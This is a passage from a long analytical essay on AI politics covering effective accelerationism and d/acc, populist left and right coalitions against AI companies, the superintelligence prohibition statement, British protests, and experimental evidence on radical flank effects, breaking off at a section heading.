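Bayeslord traced some of his alarm to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In bayeslord's admittedly loose paraphrase, Bostrom recommended a world government with universal surveillance and predictive policing. Bostrom argued only that a civilization might need such things if it discovered a technology that made mass destruction easy. Bayeslord saw people close to these ideas, such as the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gaining money and political influence, and he thought controls on technology might arrive quickly.

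Verdon was still making this case in 2026, when he spoke to the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold. He said the greatest danger was a large gap in AI capabilities, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict what they would do and dominate them. He wants to spread capabilities as widely as possible and favours open source as an imperfect way to do this. He also argued that concentrated power attracts people who want to abuse it, so the good character of whoever builds a central system offers little protection.

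Hsu argued that a pause would need an authority over every country, because any country that stayed out and kept building would win. Whoever ran that authority could then control everyone else. Verdon agreed and added that the authority would have to watch "every person in a basement".

An AI treaty would not necessarily require a world government. Countries have restricted chemical weapons by treaty, with international inspectors and no common government. How much policing an AI treaty would need depends on how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous system. If it takes enormous data centers, inspectors have a limited number of sites to watch. If a few ordinary machines are enough, the basement in Verdon's argument becomes a real problem, but his plan to give everyone access would also let many more people build dangerous systems.

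His two aims, making AI advance faster and spreading it more evenly, can also conflict. If only a few companies can pay for the most advanced systems, removing restrictions may help them pull further ahead. Open source helps only when someone with a strong model chooses to release it.

### How the label travelled

Supporters identified themselves by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter names or profiles, and the founders had written no rules about who could do so. Bayeslord told Andreessen that the founders were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they published some principles and relied on hints for the rest. He found that saying little explicitly gave critics less to attack.

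Jokes about the label and variants of it followed. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, counted at least seven variants by late 2023 and quoted a Twitter user who had challenged Jezos to name ten. Another user called such labels "pronouns for tech people". Many who adopted the label were ordinary users, perhaps hoping to be grouped with the famous founders and investors who also used it.

Those included Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, which invests in young companies. The New Atlantis lists others who took an interest, including Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former official, and the co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Not all of them put the label on their profiles.

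Andreessen's conversation with the founders shows how little it took to qualify as an effective accelerationist. He was unsure whether he fully counted as one and asked them to judge. He then gave his own version, arguing that the main problem since the 1970s has been stagnation, which wastes opportunities and turns politics into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, so society needs more technology and growth. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Verdon replied, "Nailed it."

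That summary doesn't mention thermodynamics, capitalism as a form of intelligence, or machines succeeding humanity. Even the founders' notes attribute the last of these views only to "parts of e/acc". Another adopter, the investor Joe Lonsdale, hoped for a cultural and then a technological renaissance in the West. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a libertarian writes that he looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. In an informal Twitter poll described by The New Atlantis, e/acc supporters split roughly evenly between left and right. They needed to share little more than a liking for technological progress and a dislike of the people they called "decels", short for decelerationists. An e/acc label on someone's profile is therefore weak evidence of their views on any particular AI law.

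In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which gave the outlook a much larger audience. He credited technology and free markets with most of what makes life better, and argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". His list of enemies included risk management, tech ethics, and trust and safety. He used Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", as the founders had, and, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), described Beff Jezos as a "patron saint of techno-optimism". But the manifesto was the work of one rich investor backed by his firm, and nobody in e/acc had authorized it or could have stopped it.

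Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in December and described him as the leader of e/acc, which had called itself leaderless. The "stars" Freeman described in the women's movement often suffered for this kind of attention, but Verdon made use of it. He confirmed who he was and, before the end of the month, recorded a long interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

The founders' provocative style worried some sympathizers. In 2023 the musician Grimes warned them that they were frightening people at nonprofits into demanding regulation. She was predicting a negative radical flank effect from rhetoric alone. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc had nothing against work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and called this work valuable "reliability engineering". People who knew e/acc only from its jokes could easily have missed its support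 for alignment work.

### Buterin's rival version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He changed the label e/acc to d/acc, where the "d" stands for several words, mainly defence, decentralization, democracy and differential.

Buterin accepts much of the accelerationist case. He thinks that most technology has been good for people, that delay does harm and that concentrated power is dangerous. But he wants to choose which technologies to accelerate, and he favours those that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. People who liked technology but feared advanced AI could now express both views in a profile name.

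Other people soon modified his version too. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, advertised a start-up programme called "def/acc" alongside its interview with Buterin. The programme paid founders' living expenses for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies. The label had begun as a joke about effective altruists, and an organization with roots in their movement was now advertising funding for safety technology under a variant of it.

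Buterin and Verdon debated in 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarizes e/acc as a call for the fastest possible progress and d/acc as a call for more care, to avoid both concentrated power and a loss of control. Coinlive reported that Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. Both men fear concentrated power, so they differ mainly over whether faster progress would concentrate it further.

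d/acc is difficult to put into practice because defence and attack often use the same tools. A system that finds software flaws can help both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Somebody has to decide which uses to encourage, and accelerationists distrust anyone with that job. Investors and engineers can choose for themselves without a regulator, as they do in the start-up programme. This speeds up defence but doesn't slow down dangerous systems.

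### Does the physics tell anyone what to do?

Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that facts about what happens do not establish what ought to happen. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this with a story about a doctor who can treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the ecology, but that is not a reason to let her die.

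In one of his two replies, Verdon told Hsu that energy is a better measure of progress than suffering because the capture of free energy is an objective quantity in physics and suffering is not. But being easy to measure doesn't make something worth having. The sun releases far more energy than any civilization and has lasted for billions of years, but nobody thinks this makes it better off than we are.

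His other reply is "accelerate or die". He argues that groups that stop adapting lose to groups that keep going, so anyone who wants to be part of the future should join in. This avoids Hume's problem, since it starts from something most people already want. But Verdon says he is at peace with many possible futures, including one with machines that have no connection to humans, although he hopes for a partnership that benefits both people and machines. Someone who mainly wants human beings to survive has little reason to accelerate unless that partnership is likely, and the physics does not show that it is.

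Verdon also says that nobody has the power to stop progress, while warning that a world government could stifle it. Both claims can be true, because competition punishes a country for slowing down only if another country speeds up, and a world government would have no rivals. But then progress is not inevitable, and people have a choice about it. Mike Brock, a former technology executive, objects to the language of inevitability for this reason in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*. He argues that it makes public debate look futile and critics look like enemies of progress.

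Hsu, who is friendly to e/acc, raised the more practical objection that people who fear AI could welcome as much experimentation as possible and still want to keep the chance of a disaster for humanity very low. Verdon replied that they can't have both, because breakthroughs are also rare and unpredictable, and anyone who removes the extremes will lose them. This overstates the problem, since drug trials and test flights let people try risky new things while limiting how many can be hurt. Verdon is right that such precautions involve a sacrifice, because they take time and probably prevent some good products, but people can choose how much to give up.

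### Whose interests does it serve?

Many of e/acc's best-known supporters invest in technology companies and stand to gain from lighter rules. In May 2025, Brock accused Andreessen and his firm of preaching inevitability to the public while protecting insiders. The technology critic Molly White makes a related complaint about both e/acc and effective altruism in *Effective obfuscation*. She argues that if people believe AI is about to destroy the world or cure every disease, they will pay less attention to badly paid data workers, biased algorithms and artists who are losing their rights.

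Accelerationists answer that regulation has its own beneficiaries. Verdon told Hsu that warnings of AI doom seem to go together with regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He has also defended billionaires, describing them on Fridman's podcast as a kind of "proof-of-stake voting", as Fortune (2023) reported. In a proof-of-stake cryptocurrency, people who put up more coins have more say in which transactions go through, and they lose coins if they cheat. On this view, people's wealth is evidence that they have allocated resources well, and it gives them a lot to lose by allocating them badly.

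The first answer has some force, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. The second confirms much of the critics' complaint, which is that people with more money have more say. The comparison also fails for harm to bystanders, because a billionaire who backs a dangerous system can lose his investment, but other people may lose much more. None of this makes the case for growth false, and an investor can believe an argument that he profits from.

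Verdon has a financial stake in rapid AI growth. At about the time he wrote the notes, he was founding Extropic, which designs very low-power chips that use the natural randomness of electronic circuits. Such chips could be very valuable if AI grows quickly and runs short of energy.

### 2025 and 2026

By 2026 Verdon was spending more time on hardware and sounded more conciliatory. He told Hsu that every AI laboratory had been a "doomer lab" when he came to the San Francisco area a little over three years earlier, and that e/acc had supplied the missing opposition. He now wanted a synthesis, and had come to a conference full of his critics to look for one. In September Extropic announced AI models designed for its Z1 chip. The company's *Z1T* (2026) reports that they achieve a more than hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over ordinary graphics chips.

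Andreessen's firm, a16z, still gave him a platform, and in April it published his debate with Buterin as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). But by then Andreessen was putting a lot of money into formal politics through Leading the Future.

Some people from this circle entered government. O'Neill became deputy secretary of health and human services in 2025, a post with little direct bearing on AI law. Two a16z partners also joined the Trump administration, Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI and Scott Kupor as head of the office that manages the federal workforce. Their experience and connections are enough to explain these appointments without any influence from e/acc.

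Verdon stayed in business, but he too dealt with the government. In July 2026, his company, Extropic (2026), announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to expand its kind of computing and bring it onshore. The founders' notes had recommended letting the free market find uses for a new technology.

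## The case for a broad coalition built on visible harms

People who pay more for electricity, fear for their jobs or worry about what a chatbot tells their children already have a complaint about AI, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. Leicht expected such people to pull a safety movement away from its purpose. Other campaigners want to build the movement around them. These campaigners argue that a worker, a parent and a safety researcher can back the same rules for different reasons, and that there are far more workers and parents than researchers.

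### Who controls AI

AI populists do not oppose the technology itself. In *Who we are*, Guardrails Alliance calls itself "not anti-technology" and objects that "a handful of unaccountable billionaires" control AI. It wants a broad coalition of union members, parents, safety researchers and progressives who have spent decades fighting corporate power.

One of its senior advisers, who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, made the case in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers. The adviser argued that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also reduce the AI companies' profits, so the companies will fight it. They include Anthropic, whose reputation for caution the adviser suspects is "a hollow branding exercise". In the adviser's view, safety advocates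 therefore face the same kind of fight that unions and the populist left have had with other industries, and can borrow their methods. The adviser also argued that laws against nearer harms, such as chatbots in schools or the denial of health benefits, would help because those harms leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe.

The argument works well for a pause, which would cost the companies a great deal. In general, though, a policy's effect on profits is a poor guide to its effect on safety. A heavy tax on AI companies would hurt them without making any model safer, while better protection against the theft of models might serve both the companies and the public. The safety groups would also lose a major donor if they treated every AI company as an opponent. In practice the populists have been more flexible. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war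 chest* (2026) reports that Guardrails and a group funded by Anthropic both supported Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary.

Bores had written a state law that makes large AI developers disclose their safety protocols. One of his advertisements featured the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who, by his family's account, spent months talking to ChatGPT before he took his own life. Most voters can understand why those parents want companies held to account, even though few have a view on safety protocols.

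The populists' other aim is to make the industry's campaign money a liability for candidates. Candidates accept outside help because advertisements win votes, but the help may lose more votes than it wins if campaigners publicize the donors and attack whoever benefits. Campaigners can achieve this without matching the industry's spending. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules. The threat applied to both parties, since the Alliance's targets that month included a Democrat.

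Donors can also respond to pressure. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers. AI companies cannot easily replace those workers, so pressure from them may work faster than persuading voters.

Unions are harder to recruit than the populists' language suggests. Anthropic's chief executive warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Yet Mills Rodrigo (2026) found in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many unions see reasons to back the industry. A new data center can create work for electricians even if its software threatens office workers' jobs, and both groups may belong to unions.

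### Conservatives against the technology companies

The MAGA populists use similar language. Amy Kremer, the chair of Humans First, founded Women for Trump and helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Kremer (2026) wrote in a Washington Times opinion piece that it was time to tell "the Big AI billionaires" that "our values and movement are not for sale". NDTV reports that she has also accused lawmakers who do nothing about AI of taking the industry's money, and complained that a ham sandwich faces more regulations than AI.

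Some of this faction's demands are stricter than those of the safety groups. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) describes a letter in which Kremer, Steve Bannon and dozens of others asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before companies release them. By contrast, Bores's law in New York mainly requires disclosure.

Left-wing and right-wing populists both oppose a small group of very rich companies, which they suspect of having bought politicians, and both dislike data centers. Steve Bannon has sided with Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on restricting data centers, though he still disagrees with them about immigration, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*.

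They disagree about Donald Trump. Shaunna Thomas, a founder of Guardrails, wants to stop "this autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector", as quoted by Blavity. Kremer wants Trump to side with her against the same companies. Gage notes that the AI populists also hope to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. That gives loyal Republicans a reason to stay away. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that if Republican politicians turned against AI, they would break up the alliance between Trump's base and his supporters in the technology industry.

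Humans First began as an attempt to bring the two sides together. Its first meeting included Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had risen to prominence in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. Exactly a month later, the group announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

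Its opponents used this history. When the group planned simultaneous protests against data centers, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, in the conservative Daily Wire, accused it of posing as conservative while organizing through a left-wing network. A writer in The New Republic replied that handing the campaign to conservatives "sounds like coalition-building, not deceit".

Leicht had predicted accusations of this kind. Kremer's and Bannon's politics are not in doubt, but a senator who sees a Humans First rally now has reason to wonder how many of the people there would ever vote Republican. Left and right may find it easier to support the same law through separate organizations than to work within a single one. Axios reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is trying something similar and hopes to cooperate with libertarian Republicans on surveillance.

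### Opposing one data center at a time

Neighbours can campaign against a particular building without a national organization. In north Devon, residents are campaigning against a large data center and battery site that XLinks wants to build near Great Torrington. A campaigner told Socialist Worker, a newspaper that openly takes the protesters' side, that hundreds of people have come to public meetings. He also told Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, that there had been "no genuine consultation".

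A group like this nearly meets the conditions under which Freeman thought informal groups could work. It has one definite task, and its members live near each other and can talk often. It also avoids some of the problems Leicht foresaw for a safety movement, because it doesn't have to revise its demand when the technology changes and anyone can see whether the building goes up.

Guardrails reports that local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and that developers cancelled a record 20 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures come from a campaign group and count short delays together with outright defeats, and developers may have cancelled some projects for commercial reasons. Still, the opposition is broad, since American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the local ballot measures on them in November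 2026.

Local groups have less power over what happens elsewhere. A company that loses in one town can apply in another, and a national government can overrule the town. In east London, the campaign group Nijjor Manush opposes a data center at the old Truman Brewery on Brick Lane, mainly because the area badly needs housing. One of its speakers said the housing minister had disregarded objections from residents and the council. Even complete success in Devon and Brick Lane would leave companies free to train and release whatever models they like on computers elsewhere. Refusals by enough towns could slow the companies down, but residents would still have no say over how anyone tested the models.

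### One demand, many reasons

A coalition can hold together if it asks for one thing that every member supports. Suppose a parents' group wants age limits on chatbots, a union wants a say before an employer automates a department, and safety researchers want tests of the most powerful models. All of them might support a law that makes companies report serious accidents to a public agency. If the researchers insist on a preamble about extinction, the union may leave. The members therefore keep their reasons out of the joint text and continue to campaign separately for their other goals.

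The Future of Life Institute took this approach in its statement on superintelligence, launched on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces in full the institute's press release, which defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

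The signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope on AI, and Prince Harry. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

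They gave different reasons. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity".

The statement mentions none of these reasons, nor does it mention extinction or jobs. It also doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would detect a violation, how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. Each omission probably allowed someone to sign who would otherwise have refused. A nationalist, for example, might have rejected a call for an international agency. Because the prohibition covers only systems that do not yet exist, an entrepreneur such as Richard Branson could sign without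 objecting to any product now on sale.

The omissions also let signatories disagree about what they had signed. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". A comparison with medicine could reconcile the two descriptions, since the law forbids the sale of a new medicine until a regulator finds it safe, and people don't usually call this a ban on medicine. But medicine has a regulator and established trials, and the statement proposes no equivalent. Legislators acting on it would have to supply these, and Bannon and Rice might then want different laws. A text like this can help put superintelligence on the agenda, but it gives its supporters little guidance for drafting a bill.

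### Weak claims and useful enemies

Safety advocates have reason to worry about the accuracy of their new allies' claims. In a dispute over water in Devon, XLinks says its cooling system will reuse water in a closed loop and will not drain local supplies. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor who opposes the project, says it will need billions of litres in a very dry year. If the company can prove it is right, it can easily make all its critics look careless, including those who raised other concerns. Politicians who learn that the warning about water was false may then be less willing to listen to warnings about extinction.

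The coalition answers that its members share a demand and need not vouch for each other's evidence. Members therefore do not have to repeat a bad claim, but they may still be photographed beside a placard that makes one. A better remedy in Devon would be to require the developer to publish its expected water use, including in drought years, before the council decides. National averages would not settle the matter, because it depends on how much water the area has to spare. The objections about consultation would stand even if water proved plentiful.

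Many critics on the left find the claim that AI could cause extinction weak. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines governments ignoring aviation experts who study drones hitting passenger jets, while most of the money goes to people who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into humans. Greenwood's point is that far-fetched dangers can take money and attention from ordinary ones. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) describes a related view, that language models only produce likely sequences of words, and traces it through left-wing magazines and the work of the linguist Emily Bender. The writer Cory Doctorow similarly calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

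If that is all AI is, warnings about its terrible power are free advertising. They may also help employers. The sociologist Alex Hanna told Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, that "AI is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". Staff who believe a machine can replace them are in a weaker position to ask for a raise, even if it can't.

Talk of dangerous power can help a company sell its product or impress investors, but it is much harder to see how a company would gain from a ban on building the product it has promised those investors. The charge therefore fits executives' speeches better than it fits the superintelligence statement. "Autocomplete" describes how a model produces text and tells us little about what the model can do. By September 2026, British newspapers were reporting on AI agents that had hacked into companies. Greenwood's comparison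 to dogs is funny because everyone knows that dogs will not grow thumbs, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about advanced AI.

The worry about money and attention is more serious, because campaigners have limited time and legislators take up only a few AI bills a year. But the two camps can sometimes work together. The Future of Life Institute and Encode, the youth group that Leicht admires, both signed a worker-centred statement on AI published by the Economic Policy Institute, alongside the Service Employees International Union and civil rights organizations.

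### Together and apart in Britain

PauseAI's partner in the London march of February 2026 was Pull the Plug, then only a few months old. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" of the argument between people who fear extinction and people who object to present harms.

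One version of the sign-up page called the event the PauseAI and Pull the Plug "AI Safety March", and another called it the "March Against the Machines". The page's only demand was that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause, provided that all the others paused too and independent auditors checked. Pull the Plug's own main demand is for citizens' assemblies with legally binding power over AI development. The two demands are partly compatible, but an assembly might listen to the evidence and vote against a pause.

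People brought their own concerns to the march. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag calling AI "the thief of everything", and a lecturer who had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices gave a speech that barely mentioned AI. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, describes "thousands" of marchers, which is hard to believe because Pull the Plug itself counted only 500 people over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards.

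In September PauseAI UK protested separately outside Downing Street. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had two participants. This growth counts against the view that only visible harms can bring in the public. A warning about extinction evidently can too, when it comes from an insider and the news seems to support it, although signing up takes little effort and many of the newcomers may drift away.

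On December 5, Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through central London in another March Against the Machines. Thirty-five of them had come by coach from north Devon. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, a short item (Mills, 2026), lists Extinction Rebellion as a joint organizer and reports that PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to its own rally two weeks earlier. Both details need better confirmation.

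Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to the December march, listed surveillance, misinformation, stolen copyright and environmental damage as grievances but did not mention extinction. The march was open to "any and all organisations". The form offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, so someone marching only because of extinction risk would have had to tick "Other".

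## Do radicals help or hurt moderates? Evidence from other movements

Leicht worries that people will judge careful AI safety researchers by the rowdiest protest they see on the news. But the protest could also make the researchers look sensible by comparison. Social scientists have looked for both effects in campaigns over civil rights, farm animals and the climate. They often find that radicals help moderates a little, but one very large experiment found no help, and some studies of real events have found harm.

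### Four mechanisms

Suppose a residents' association wants its council to build a pedestrian crossing on a busy road. It writes letters and holds meetings, but the council doesn't act. Then a second group starts sitting in the road at rush hour to demand the same crossing.

The association may now look more reasonable by comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect.

The sit-downs may also put the crossing in the local paper. That attention helps the association much more if reporters ask why people want a crossing than if they write only about the traffic jam.

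The council might also bargain, offering the association a crossing in the hope that the sit-downs will stop. For this to work, the councillors only have to want the road clear and think a deal will clear it, and nobody has to like the association any better.

Or drivers may decide that everyone who wants a crossing is a nuisance. The people in the road have then hurt the reputation of an association that had no say in what they did. Psychologists call this kind of guilt by association "assimilation".

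All of this can happen at once, because people react differently. A driver may be furious with both groups while a councillor quietly arranges to meet the association. A survey of drivers would miss the bargaining, and the council's minutes would record that the association got its crossing but probably not the reason the council agreed to it.

### Money for the civil rights movement

Haines's study of civil rights funding starts in 1952 and counts money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. According to Morgan, the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell at the Student Non-Violent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups in the study. Haines concluded that the emergence of radical alternatives led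 white donors to back the moderates instead of turning against the movement.

The figures in this work are too patchy to justify calling the theory "fairly well demonstrated in history", as a writer in Waging Nonviolence (2022) did when relying on the work to argue for disruptive climate protest. Morgan points out that 46% of the income data is estimated or missing. Haines also had no income figures for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although their growing appeal is an important part of his argument.

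Donors had other reasons to give. Between 1965 and 1970, the Ford Foundation's grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% to 40% of its domestic programme spending, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The foundation had new leaders, and its staff were pressing for more work on racial justice. Unrest in American cities may have influenced the foundation, but the moderates' own record may have done so too.

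Cause and effect could even run the other way. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) notes that a group may turn to radical tactics as a last resort because the moderates are already winning the public's attention. A researcher looking only at the totals would see the same pattern in that case.

A bigger budget also doesn't always mean that a group is getting what it wants. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the NAACP's biggest funder helped to substantially change the organization's agenda, decades before the moderates' income rose in Haines's data.

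Haines also looked at the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed when many Black Americans seemed to be losing patience with gradual, legal methods. Both laws met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the National Urban League. Haines took this to mean that officials who had to choose between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones, as the bargaining mechanism predicts. But Lyndon Johnson had also won a landslide in November 1964, and his party had a larger majority when Congress took up voting rights. We can't determine how much the radicals mattered because we can't observe what Congress would have done without them.

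### Experiments with invented protesters

Simpson and colleagues recruited 2,772 Americans from an online panel for two experiments. Everyone read about two invented groups in the same movement and rated both. The second group was moderate and was always described the same way. The first had either peaceful or radical tactics and either moderate or radical demands, and the researchers assigned people to these four versions at random. Any consistent difference in how people rated the second group therefore had to come from what they had read about the first.

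In the first experiment, 1,116 participants read about a moderate animal rights group and another group that was either radical or peaceful. The radical group blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and some of its activists advocated violence against farmers. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 out of 7 among people who read about the radical group and 5.01 among those who read about the peaceful one. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, was about the climate, and its radicals damaged property and threw stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel employees. Support for the moderates was 73 on a 100-point scale when the other group was radical and 69 when it was peaceful. People were also slightly more willing to sign the moderates' petition or come to an event when the other group was radical.

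In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by almost a full point, about four times as much as they increased support for the moderates.

Radical demands had much less effect than radical tactics. In the climate experiment, some participants read about a group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and others read about one that wanted to phase them out of cars and buildings over fifteen years. The difference in demands did not significantly change how participants saw the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust what a group does more than what it writes about its aims. If they are right, PauseAI's demand for a pause may do little to make other safety groups look moderate as long as PauseAI pursues it lawfully.

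The experiments also offer some evidence of how the effect works. When the other group used radical tactics, people rated the moderates' tactics as less radical and identified more with the moderates, as a contrast effect would predict. But there was also slight evidence of tarnishing. Radical tactics led people to think that others approved of the moderates, and after the researchers controlled for this, the remaining effect on support was negative. They also warn that people read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which favours contrast. Someone who hears about the moderates a month later may remember only that some climate protesters used radical tactics.

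Dasch and colleagues ran two similar experiments with fictitious newspaper articles. In the first, 485 British participants read about students protesting because a university was cutting back on sustainable food. In one version, a second group harassed people who ignored its petition and injured a security guard. Support for the moderates was 4.12 out of 7 in this version and 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. However, participants rated the moderates as slightly more extreme when the article included the violent group, which is the opposite of what the contrast explanation predicts. Participants may have wanted to support a peaceful group after reading about the injured guard.

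The second experiment, with 455 Americans, was about a ban on fracking. The moderates gained a little from the presence of rioters and vandals, but the gain could be due to chance. The radicals scored much lower beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70). People who already sympathized with the environmental cause gave the moderates about half a point more when radicals were present, while unsympathetic people's scores barely changed. That difference between the two audiences could also be due to chance.

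In December 2025, the Stanford researcher Sebastian Kane reran part of the British experiment with 127 Americans and reported no effect on support for the moderates (*Replication of The Radical Flank*, 2025).

These experiments used different scales. To compare them, researchers use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. (The figures for Simpson and colleagues below are calculated from their averages.)

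| Experiment | Participants | What the radicals did | Change in support for the moderates (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 Americans | Blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails, sometimes advocated violence | +0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 Americans | Damaged property, threw stones and bottles at cars | +0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, university food | 485 Britons | Harassed people, injured a guard | +0.50 |
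| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 Americans | Rioted, vandalized a house, destroyed company property | +0.16 (could be chance) |
| Kane, university food | 127 Americans | Harassed people, injured a guard | +0.03 (could be chance) |

A *d* of 0.14 is small. If you picked one person at random from each version of the experiment, the one who had read about the radicals would be the stronger supporter of the moderates about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Kane's sample is so small that the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and +0.4. His result casts doubt on the 0.50 that Dasch and colleagues found, at least for Americans, but it is compatible with an effect as small as 0.14.

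A French experiment is a more serious challenge, because its sample was nearly three times as large as Simpson's two combined. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes the preregistered experiment, which used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The researchers tested reactions to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. They found no evidence that the extreme protests raised support for a more moderate climate group.

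### What happens to the cause

Moderate groups can gain supporters even as support for the cause they share with radicals falls. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. Extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, lowered support for the movement in all six. In five of them, people who reacted badly to the protesters also supported the movement's central cause less. This happened largely regardless of their ideology.

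The French researchers found that extreme protests also reduced support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and that more extreme protests reduced it further.

Other researchers have found that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for climate policies or in people's plans to eat less meat. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 Britons. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme tactics put people off the activists, but the team found no evidence that they harmed the wider movement.

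Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, got a similar result in Germany. About 1,700 people read a news story about a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. Some versions put the protesters in a park, and others had them blocking traffic on the street next to it. People thought worse of the blockade, but their support for the protesters' demands did not change significantly. The audience was friendly, though, since the researchers had recruited volunteers through social media and their own mailing list, who rated the protest in the park 8 out of 11.

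The French experiment deserves the most weight because its sample was representative and large enough to detect small losses. Studies with a few hundred people could easily miss such losses, so they don't necessarily contradict it.

### The M25 blockade

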